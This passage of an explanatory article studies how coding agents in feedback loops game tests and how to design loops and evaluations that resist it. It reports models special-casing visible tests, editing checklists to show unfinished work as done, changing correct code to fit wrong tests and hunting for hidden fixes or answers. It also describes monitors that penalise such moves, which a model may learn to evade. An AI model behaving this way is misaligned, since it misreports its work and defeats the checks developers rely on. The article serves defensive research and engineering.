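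If the gap came mainly from a lack of feedback on combined features, making tests of those combinations visible should close it. Zhao and colleagues tried this and got mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Some agents were apparently unable to combine the features, so more tests couldn't help them.

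Zhao and colleagues also have a stake in the comparison of strategies, because they work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three of the four wrote the paper that introduced it. However, the results don't make AIDE look good, and the paper reports that AIDE chose the lookup table over a real compiler.

### Do extra rounds close the gap?

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step of the search and found no reliable decline. Some gap is expected early, when the code is unfinished, but it would shrink if more rounds turned rough programs into sound ones. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The worst gaps persisted and often grew. The typical gap stayed flatter with Autoresearch than with AIDE or Linear, but it didn't disappear.

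A growing gap doesn't always mean that the code is getting worse. Suppose a program goes from passing 40% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones to passing 95% and 60%. Its gap grows from 5 points to 35, although it now works much better. We would need a curve of held-out scores, not just of the gap, to distinguish this from gaming. The result still matters to anyone who runs a loop, because more search didn't make the visible score more trustworthy.

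In an earlier study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues followed agents for 100 steps. In 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The visible score measured the speed of the kernel alone, while the private score measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a gain in the visible score exceeded the share with a gain in the private score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

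The study counted every visible gain without a real gain as reward hacking, which is too broad a definition. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training about 1% faster, and random variation between runs could easily hide a gain that small. So some of the "hacks" were probably legitimate improvements to code that had little effect on training time. Others were real exploits, such as code that worked only for the particular data sizes in the test. The study shows that later steps increasingly produced visible gains with no practical value, but not how many of those gains came from gaming.

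The team also had the model review its own history for signs of gaming, but this did not reliably reduce gaming. When it did so after each new best score, the gaming rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of ten algorithm problems.

### How feedback can produce gaming within a session

A model's output depends on its prompt and its weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights stay fixed during a loop, but the prompt changes every round. In the `median` example, the first prompt contained no tests, but the second gave the failed test's input and the required answer. The model can use these to write a special case, which may be the easiest change that passes if it can't find the general fix. The loop adds to this effect by rejecting honest code that fails and accepting the special case.

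Early evidence of this effect came from writing tasks. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had a model revise college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the same model scored each version out of 10 and suggested changes. People with a humanities background scored the essays using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

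With GPT-3.5, the model judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Another copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a model as judge. It appeared when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and grew when both saw three instead of one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the difference between model and human scores was not statistically significant. Scores were less inflated with GPT-4. The experiment used only 23 original essays, and both models are long out of date.

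Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent 2024 paper on feedback loops, whose first author is also named Pan. In that experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic, as measured with simulated people. The toxicity was a side effect that the loop didn't measure, whereas in the essay experiment the score itself stopped tracking quality.

Neither design compares feedback with an equal number of independent attempts. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) came closer. In one of its tasks, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to show work as finished when it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts. It did so in 2% of conversations when the prompt included its low reward and a request to reflect before trying again. Other models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview,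 went from just above 0% to as much as 97%.

Extra attempts alone can't plausibly explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. An event that never occurs in 10,000 tries probably has a rate below 0.03%, and at that rate a conversation would need more than 60 tries to have a 2% chance of producing it. Feedback evidently helped the model find the shortcut. But the task offered no way to earn a high reward without gaming, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback makes a model prefer gaming to a real solution.

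There is less evidence on code. *COBALT* (2026) gave models wrong test results about correct programs and let them change their own code but not the tests. Even recent models often changed correct code to fit the wrong tests, and training on examples with wrong feedback only partly reduced this. *COBALT* calls this in-context reward hacking, but it closely resembles the harm from self-written tests that Chen, Tao and colleagues measured, and some of it is probably error rather than gaming.

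Zhong and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for deliberate gaming on code. Allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate by only five points, and part of that increase may come from having more chances. Feedback can clearly produce gaming within a session, but the large effects so far come from essays and artificial tasks.

### Shortcuts that a model may bring to the loop

Developers train many coding models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a programming task many times, software runs the tests, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on passing, an honest solution and a gamed one get the same reward, so training can reinforce both. The model could then game the tests in a later loop, even on its first attempt.

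In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) argues that commercial models have already learned shortcuts in this way. Gui gave eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, 20 tasks from the open-source Linux kernel, video software FFmpeg and compiler project LLVM. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline. Each model attempted every task three times. The tasks came from a private collection, and the sandbox had no network access. Gui also removed the developers' later fixes from each project's history. The models could read the code but not change it.

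Gui then searched the records for attempts to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some agents looked for the developers' fix in the project's later history. Others searched leftover data that normal work doesn't involve, or looked elsewhere on the machine for newer code or hidden tests. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model made such an attempt. The two exceptions were the simple tasks of correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to an image format.

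Models differed a great deal. Of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, Gui flagged MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine and Kimi K2.7 on one, for a search that Gui considers ordinary work on that task. These counts favor the hypothesis, because a task counts as flagged if any of its three runs contains a single flagged action.

Gui argues that reinforcement learning caused this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test that, because it doesn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them probably come from the models themselves, but they could come from any stage of training. Human developers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and models may have learned the habit from what developers write. Gui also doesn't report telling the agents not to use existing fixes.

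In one record, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that the task was "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files. This record fits Gui's explanation better than most, but a model could learn to reason this way from reading about benchmarks as well as from training on similar tasks.

Opus 4.8 showed almost none of this behaviour, apart from the same kind of ordinary search. By contrast, an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, found that in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Opus 4.8 solved at its Max setting, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

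Both results can be right, because Cursor's agents worked on a public benchmark where the fix was available, while Gui's worked on private tasks where it wasn't. Gui also counted routine browsing of a project's history as honest. Cursor's figures also suggest that Opus could have solved most of the tasks on which it retrieved the fix. It retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell only 14 points without access.

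### Experiments that train the same model

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks whose rewards it could earn by gaming. To test whether this training caused gaming, the researchers measured the model's cheating rate on separate impossible tasks before and after it. The rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench version of these tasks, but only slightly on the SWE-bench version.

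Some versions of the model had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming an evaluation. They learned to game the programming tests too, and continuing to reward them for following the rules during the programming training didn't reduce the gaming.

The Qwen Team found a similar effect in *The Verification Horizon*, using training tasks built from real software projects. They trained a Qwen-Turbo model on test results alone, and again with a monitor that reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

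| | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The model trained without the monitor has better test results, but the monitor flagged more than 40% of its passes. The flagged share grew during training, and late in the run its unflagged passes fell sharply. The improvement from training with the monitor is less certain than it appears, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to evaluate it. That model may have learned partly to avoid what the monitor detects.

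Whether training leads to gaming depends partly on chance. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. Seven ended with a model that passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time but the full set less than 2% of the time. Two runs collapsed and ended with a model that passed no tests, and one ended with a model that didn't game the tests but passed few of them. In ten more runs with a different value for one training parameter, only two ended in gaming.

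*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that even a small share of bad examples in an earlier stage of training could make a model much more likely to game tests during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues, who cite this result, put the share at 1%. The paper used deliberately simple tasks in which the model could edit both its solution and the test file.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that gaming was harder than expected to produce by reinforcement learning, using about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a habit of gaming from one problem to another. In other training experiments, they found that GPT-OSS models did this far more readily. Khursheed and colleagues used a GPT-OSS model, so their rise from 3% to 38% may be larger than the same training would produce in other models.

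### When gaming starts

If failures during a session drive models to game the check, gaming should begin late. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs, 314 of which contained gaming, and found this pattern. The median first attempt at gaming came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The late timing may be partly an artefact, because a run that stops soon after a successful exploit will always have that exploit near its end.

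*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a hidden copy of the solution that they could find. The models often played several games before using the copy, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Remembering that the shortcut worked may make a model more likely to use it again. But some runs may be more prone to gaming from the start, which alone would produce the same pattern.

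*Breaking Bad* (2026) looked for signs of pressure in the models' internal activity, using a signal that tracks how badly a task is going. On the impossible tasks, this signal peaked in the turn after the model first edited a test. The peak could reflect either the decision to break a rule or the failures before it, so its timing alone doesn't show that mounting failure caused the edit.

Ghosh found that 16 of 55 special cases came before any test had run, which is hard to explain by feedback alone. Gui's agents also searched for answers without ever receiving a test result. This behavior could come from a habit learned in training, but it doesn't have to. Ghosh's agents had read the test file, so they already knew the answer that a failed test would have given them.

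## How can a loop be built and measured so that its verdict can be trusted?

The failures in the earlier sections have different causes, and no single defence prevents all of them. For example, running the original tests stops a model from passing by editing them, but not from passing by writing a special case into its own code. The following loop combines several defences.

```
prompt = task
for round in 0, 1, ..., retry_budget:
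    work = generate(prompt)
    if work.reports_conflict:
        return work, "requirements conflict"
    result = run(visible_tests, clean_copy(work))
    if result.passed and grader_accepts(task, work, result):
        if run(final_tests, clean_copy(work)).passed:
            return work, "accepted"
        return work, "failed final tests"
    prompt = revise(task, work, result)
return work, "budget exhausted"
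```

A person handles every outcome except "accepted" and can use the label to decide where to start. A conflict calls for a decision about the requirements, while an exhausted budget may only call for a better programmer.

### The original tests on a clean copy

If the harness runs the tests in the folder where the agent worked, it may run weakened tests or pick up altered settings and leftover files. It is safer to make a new copy of the original project, add only the source files the task allows the agent to change, and run the original tests there.

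Rerunning the checks in a fresh copy of the agent's branch isn't enough, because the copy includes any tests the agent changed. In a tutorial from the web-hosting company Vercel, a separate verifier agent with read-only access reruns the checks this way. In one exercise, the reader narrows a test so that it no longer covers uppercase input. The test still passes, so the verifier has to catch the problem by reading the changes. Restoring the original test file is more dependable when the task gives no reason to change it.

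In *Loop Engineering*, Gibbs (2026) gives the general rule that the builder should not be allowed to change the checks or expected results. Neither Gibbs nor Vercel measures the benefit. The rule takes little effort to apply, but it stops only tampering, which accounted for few of the cheating episodes in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

### Final tests that the model has not seen

Special-casing requires a known input, so the natural defence is a second set of tests that never enters a prompt. This set also catches code that was not written to cheat but handles little beyond the visible tests, which is the main source of the gap in SpecBench. The second set should differ in kind from the visible tests. If nobody thought of duplicate values when writing tests for `median`, a random split of those tests leaves both sets without them.

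A program that fails the final tests should go to a person and not back into the loop. A retry with the failure message would turn the final tests into visible ones. Even a retry with no message gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

The loop still needs visible tests, since Zhong and colleagues' agents solved fewer ordinary tasks without them.

### Permission to report a conflict

If a test contradicts the description and the loop allows only a pass or another round, the model can finish only by writing code that violates the description. Adding a third outcome, in which the model reports the contradiction, lets the developer correct the test or the description, whichever is out of date.

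There is fairly good evidence that agents cheat less when they can report a problem with a task. GPT-5's cheating fell sharply when Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person, and no model cheated when Ozer and Nti's instructions gave the specification priority and allowed agents to report a conflict. A model may also report a conflict to escape a hard task, so developers should check how many of the reported conflicts are real.

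### Property tests

Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, differential tests and end-to-end tests for code written by agents. Claude writes about 90% of the code for the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The article offers a company's practical advice with examples, but no experiment comparing the three kinds of test.

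A *property test* states a rule that must hold for every valid input. A library then generates many inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. Here are two rules for `median`, written for the Python library Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

lists = st.lists(st.integers(-1000, 1000), min_size=1)

@given(lists)
def test_middle(values):
    m = median(values)
    assert sum(v <= m for v in values) >= len(values) / 2
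    assert sum(v >= m for v in values) >= len(values) / 2

@given(lists)
def test_mirror(values):
    assert median([-v for v in values]) == -median(values)
```

The first rule requires at least half the values to be no larger than the median and at least half to be no smaller. The version of `median` that removes duplicates breaks this rule. It returns 3 for the list 1, 1, 5, but only one of the three values is 3 or more. However, the model's faulty first attempt, which always returns a middle element, satisfies the rule on every list.

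The first attempt fails the second rule. Changing the sign of every value should change the sign of the median, but the function returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 and −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4. The version with a special case for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 also fails, because the library soon generates other lists of even length.

Generated inputs are free of the bias of the agent that wrote the code, as Osmani argues, but the rules may not be. If one model writes both the program and the rules, it can build the same misreading into both.

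An Anthropic experiment shows how much a correct rule can help in finding bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs in established software. When reviewing code as an agent, it found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule that the code violated. *Fuzzing*, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, found none without the rules and one with them.

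The gain overstates what a developer would get from writing rules in advance, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke, and supplying that rule also showed the model where to look. The fuzzing result is a warning about property tests, which also rely on generated inputs. Such inputs work well on a short function like `median` but may never trigger a fault that needs a rare combination of conditions.

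### Differential tests

A *differential test* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. Python already has a median function, so the new one can be compared with it:

```python
import random, statistics

for _ in range(10_000):
    size = random.randint(1, 9)
    values = [random.randint(-50, 50) for _ in range(size)]
    assert median(values) == statistics.median(values)
```

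This method is attractive for rewriting an existing system because no one has to work out the expected answers. But it also copies the old system's mistakes, so Osmani advises keeping a list of approved differences.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a large example. Claude took about a week to write a first version, in the language Rust, of the core of the API, the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Anthropic then needed a way to check that the new version behaved like the old one. A language model can give different answers to the same request even when the software has no fault. As menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* explains, Anthropic therefore ran the model once and replayed its output through the new version, so that any difference came from the code around the model.

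In April, about 98% of the tests passed, but the two versions agreed on only about a quarter of the real inputs compared. The team also found over 100 test assertions that had become weaker in the move to Rust. These figures are Anthropic's own, and a mismatch can be harmless, but they show that a high pass rate can be weak evidence that a program is correct when a model has rewritten the tests along with it.

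A model can also game a comparison. The Russian news report *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) describes an agent that removed a difference by copying a missing tool description into the files. An engineer rejected this workaround.

People can also overlook what the comparison finds. GitLab (2026), a software development platform, used agents to replace the system that limits how often users can make requests. It ran the old and new versions side by side before switching over. The comparison flagged a difference for one limit, but the team's dashboard didn't separate a structural fault from ordinary disagreement. The team went ahead with the switch, and a small share of users briefly saw errors.

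Two systems can also agree because the inputs are too easy to reveal any differences. When GitLab's versions agreed on the first group of limits, one engineer suspected that too little traffic had reached the limits to test them, and set out to generate more.

### End-to-end tests

An *end-to-end test* uses the finished program as a user would. For an online shop, it might put an item in the basket, pay, and look for the order on the confirmation page. A unit test of the price calculation could pass even if the payment form fails to load. If a team could have only one kind of test, Osmani would choose end-to-end tests, because they show whether the whole feature works and at which step it fails.

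These tests are slower than unit tests and more often flaky, so an agent may simply rerun one until it passes.

End-to-end tests can also pass when the feature is broken. The security company Abnormal AI has its agents attach screenshots to prove that a change works. Its *Make Every PR Prove Itself* describes a page that loaded with a success code and the right title but was otherwise blank, and the harness accepted the screenshot as proof. The screenshot tool now reports what fraction of the pixels differ from the most common colour and which text appeared. An end-to-end test needs to check something the user came for, such as the order number, not just that the page loaded.

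### Mutation analysis

*Mutation analysis* checks how well a test suite catches bugs. A tool plants small bugs in a program, one at a time, and reruns the test suite on each altered version, or *mutant*. If every test still passes, the suite may have a gap. The next table shows the results of running the two original tests, `test_odd` and `test_even`, on four mutants of the correct `median` function.

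| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't sort the list | `test_odd` fails |
| Round the average down | `test_even` fails |
| Remove duplicates | Both tests pass |
| Sort from largest to smallest | Both tests pass |

The third mutant reveals that a test for duplicates is missing, and adding `median([1, 1, 5]) == 1` would detect that mutant. The fourth needs no new test, because the middle of a list is the same from either end and the altered function is still correct. Mutants that behave exactly like the original are called *equivalent*, and someone has to distinguish them from mutants that reveal real gaps in the tests.

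Mutation analysis also depends on the program it starts from. It can't plant a bug in a feature that the program lacks, so it won't reveal a forgotten requirement. If the tests' expected outputs match the program's wrong answers, the tests can detect every mutant and still be wrong.

A quicker version of the same idea is to break a copy of the program on purpose, then confirm that the check passes on the original and fails on the damaged copy. Anthropic recommends this for migrations, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT's *「100万行コード移行は4年がかり」はもう昔話 Claude Codeで「2週間」に縮める6ステップ／ベストプラクティス* (2026). Catching one deliberate fault is only a minimum. When Anthropic moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to about a million lines of Rust, the new version passed the whole test suite, but 19 new faults appeared after the merge.

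### LLMLOOP: five loops in a row

Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *LLMLOOP* (2025), combined several of these checks in a tool for Java programs. It has five loops, each with its own kind of feedback:

1. The model fixes compilation errors.
2. It fixes failures on tests supplied with the task.
3. It fixes problems found by static analysis, which inspects code without running it.
4. The tool generates new tests, and the model repairs any failures by changing the program, the tests or both.
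5. The tool plants bugs in the program, and the model improves the tests that missed them.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, on the 164 Java problems of HumanEval-X. Each problem came with example tests for the second loop and validation tests that stayed hidden until the end. The table gives the average over ten runs.

| Stage | Problems solved | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no loop | 117.5 | – |
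| Loop 1 | 125.3 | 7.8 |
| Loop 2 | 130.4 | 5.1 |
| Loop 3 | 130.5 | 0.1 |
| Loops 4 and 5, tests written by the model | 132.5 | 2.0 |
| Loops 4 and 5, tests from the tool EvoSuite | 132.6 | 0.1 |

Success rose from 71.65% to 80.85%, and the two simplest loops account for 85% of the gain. EvoSuite added almost nothing because it generates tests that record what the program already does, so they pass whether or not the program is correct. Such tests are useful later for detecting when a change alters the program's behaviour.

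Ravi and colleagues did not evaluate the quality of the improved tests, so the experiment does not show whether the fifth loop is useful. The fourth loop also breaks the rule that the model writing the code should not be able to change the checks, because a model that can correct a bad test can also weaken one that has found a real bug.

The baseline was a single call, which used far less computation than the loops. With ten separate calls per problem, at least one answer was right for 76.22% of problems, still below LLMLOOP's average for one run. LLMLOOP therefore seems to beat resampling, but the tool's default temperature is 0, so resampling with more variation might have done better.

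### A grader separate from the author

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation also reads the reasoning behind its mistakes. A separate grader receives only the task, the code and the test results. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, a judge that did not see the conversation gave scores similar to people's.

Osmani credits a separate grader with raising task success by up to 10 points in Anthropic's internal testing. This is weak evidence about loops for code, because the test was on "structured file generation" rather than code and Anthropic's pages differ on what produced the gain. *Claude Managed Agents*, which Osmani links to, credits the whole product, which also runs the sandbox and manages the prompt, and describes Claude as evaluating itself. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) credits a feature in which a separate grader applies a written rubric, and also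 reports gains of 8.4% on Word files and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. Neither page gives the number of tasks, the cost, or a comparison with the same amount of extra work and no grader.

A grader isn't necessarily strict just because it is separate from the agent that writes the code. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent wrote whole applications and another clicked through them and graded them on several criteria, each with its own minimum score. At first, the grader often identified real faults and then approved the work anyway. The engineer read the grader's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from a human judgement, and revised its prompt. It took several rounds of this to get reasonable grades.

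In one comparison, the full system produced a playable game, while a single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost over 20 times as much and also included a planning agent, so the grader's share of the improvement is unknown. With a newer model, the engineer found the grader unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably.

Adjusting a grader once may not be enough, because the model behind it and the work it grades both change. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, uses model judges and periodically recalibrates them against human grades.

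### A limit on rounds, followed by a person

A low limit on rounds loses little when most of the gains come early, and it gives wrong programs fewer chances to pass. GitLab allowed two rounds of automated review and correction before a person had to step in. It doesn't report how the limit affected errors or cost, so two is an example and not a tested optimum. A higher limit may be justified for reasoning models on hard problems.

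Human review capacity is also limited. The Claude Code team allocates reviewers by risk, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. A classifier assigns each change to a risk tier. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks, ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest need two.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to undo fell by over 40%. This doesn't show that the tiers reduced errors, because the team improved several checks at once and the mix of changes may have shifted towards easier ones. The share undone also reflects only faults that someone noticed.

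### Setting the threshold

A validator that gives a score needs a threshold, and the right one depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that delivering wrong code costs 50 times as much as a human review, and that a review always catches the error. If a program has probability *q* of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of 50 × (1 − q) reviews, and checking it costs one review. Accepting is cheaper only if:

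```
50 × (1 − q) < 1,   that is,   q > 98%
```

To apply this rule, a developer needs *labelled outputs*, which are programs that someone has judged correct or wrong by more reliable means than the validator, such as thorough tests and careful reading. The table uses invented figures for 140 correct and 60 wrong programs, each scored out of 10. People review everything the validator rejects.

| Lowest accepted score | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Accepted programs that are right | Total cost, in reviews |
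|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 (5%) | 18 (30%) | 88% | 949 |
| 7 | 14 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 95% | 368 |
| 8 | 28 (20%) | 2 (3%) | 98.2% | 186 |
| 9 | 56 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 100% | 116 |
| Review everything | – | – | – | 200 |

A threshold of 8 seems to satisfy the 98% rule only because programs that scored 9 or more raise the average. Of the 30 programs that scored at least 8 but below 9, 2 were wrong, so a program in that range is only 93% likely to be right. A threshold of 9 sends those programs to a person and lowers the total cost from 186 to 116, although it rejects twice as many correct programs.

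The validator accepted none of the 60 wrong programs in the table, but the 95% upper bound on its false-acceptance rate is still about 5%. A validator that accepts a fraction *f* of wrong programs would accept none of 60 with probability (1 − f)^60, which falls to 5% when *f* is 4.9%. At that rate, it would accept about three of the 60 on average, and the total cost would be about 259 reviews, more than the cost of reviewing everything. Ruling out a loss in this example would take about 104 wrong programs with none accepted.

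The bound also assumes that the developer chose the threshold beforehand. A developer who picks 9 because it shows no errors in this sample needs a fresh sample to confirm it. Sixty wrong programs from ten tasks are also weaker evidence than 60 from 60 separate tasks, since attempts at the same task tend to share mistakes.

### Why the labelled outputs must come from the loop

A validator's acceptance threshold set on first attempts can be far too lenient in late rounds, when mostly hard tasks remain. If a validator accepts 60% of correct programs and 2% of wrong ones, 98.6% of the programs it accepts are correct when 70% of attempts are correct. That share falls to 88% when only 20% of attempts are correct.

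Feedback from earlier rounds can also change the validator's error rates. Labelled programs from another model, or from a benchmark of first attempts, would miss both effects, so the sample should come from full runs of the loop that will be used. It should include rejected programs, which are needed to estimate false rejects, and enough late-round programs to calculate their error rates separately. If late rounds fall short of the required 98%, the loop can use a higher threshold in those rounds or send those tasks to a person.

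Changing the threshold also changes which tasks reach later rounds and what feedback the model receives. So after choosing a threshold, a developer should rerun the whole loop instead of recalculating the result from old scores.

### What an evaluation should report

A single success rate can't show whether a loop is safe to use. An evaluation needs at least the following:

- *Held-out success by round.* This is the share of all tasks with accepted, correct code after each round. Tests that decide acceptance can't measure it, because every accepted program has passed them. The evaluation needs another set.
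- *Wrong code accepted.* Both rates are useful, as a share of wrong programs and as a share of accepted ones.
- *Correct code rejected.* This includes correct programs that the loop later replaced or broke.
- *Runs that ended without an answer.* Reported conflicts, exhausted budgets and failures of the sandbox should have separate counts.
- *Total cost.* Tokens, running time, graders and human reviews all belong in it, including the cost of failed runs.
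- *A resampling baseline at equal cost.* Resampling should use the same model and validator, stop when a program passes, and have the same average spending per task.

In an invented evaluation of 100 tasks, the first two items might look like this:

| | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly accepted | 60 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Of these, correct | 59 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Held-out success so far | 59% | 71% | 75% | 76% |

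The loop accepted code for 84 tasks, and 8 of those programs were wrong. The third round added one correct program and three wrong ones, which you can't see from the 84% acceptance rate or the 76% success rate. Because that round added only four programs, a developer would want more data before removing the round.

### When held-out tests stop being held out

Developers can spoil a held-out set without showing it to the model. If they run the evaluation, read the failures, reword the repair prompt and run it again, the new prompt can carry information about the tests into the loop. After enough changes, the loop overfits the held-out tests, much as a program can overfit the tests visible to the model.

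This happens even if they look only at the total score. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a loop, all with a true success rate of 70%, and scores each on 100 tasks. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the scores were independent, the highest score would average about 79%. In practice, all the versions would usually face the same tasks, so their scores would be more alike and the highest would be less inflated.

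The usual remedy is to divide the tasks into two groups before any tuning. The developer can use the first group as often as necessary to choose prompts, graders, thresholds and round limits, then runs the finished loop once on the second. If that result leads to further changes, the second group has become tuning data, and the next version needs new tasks for its final score.
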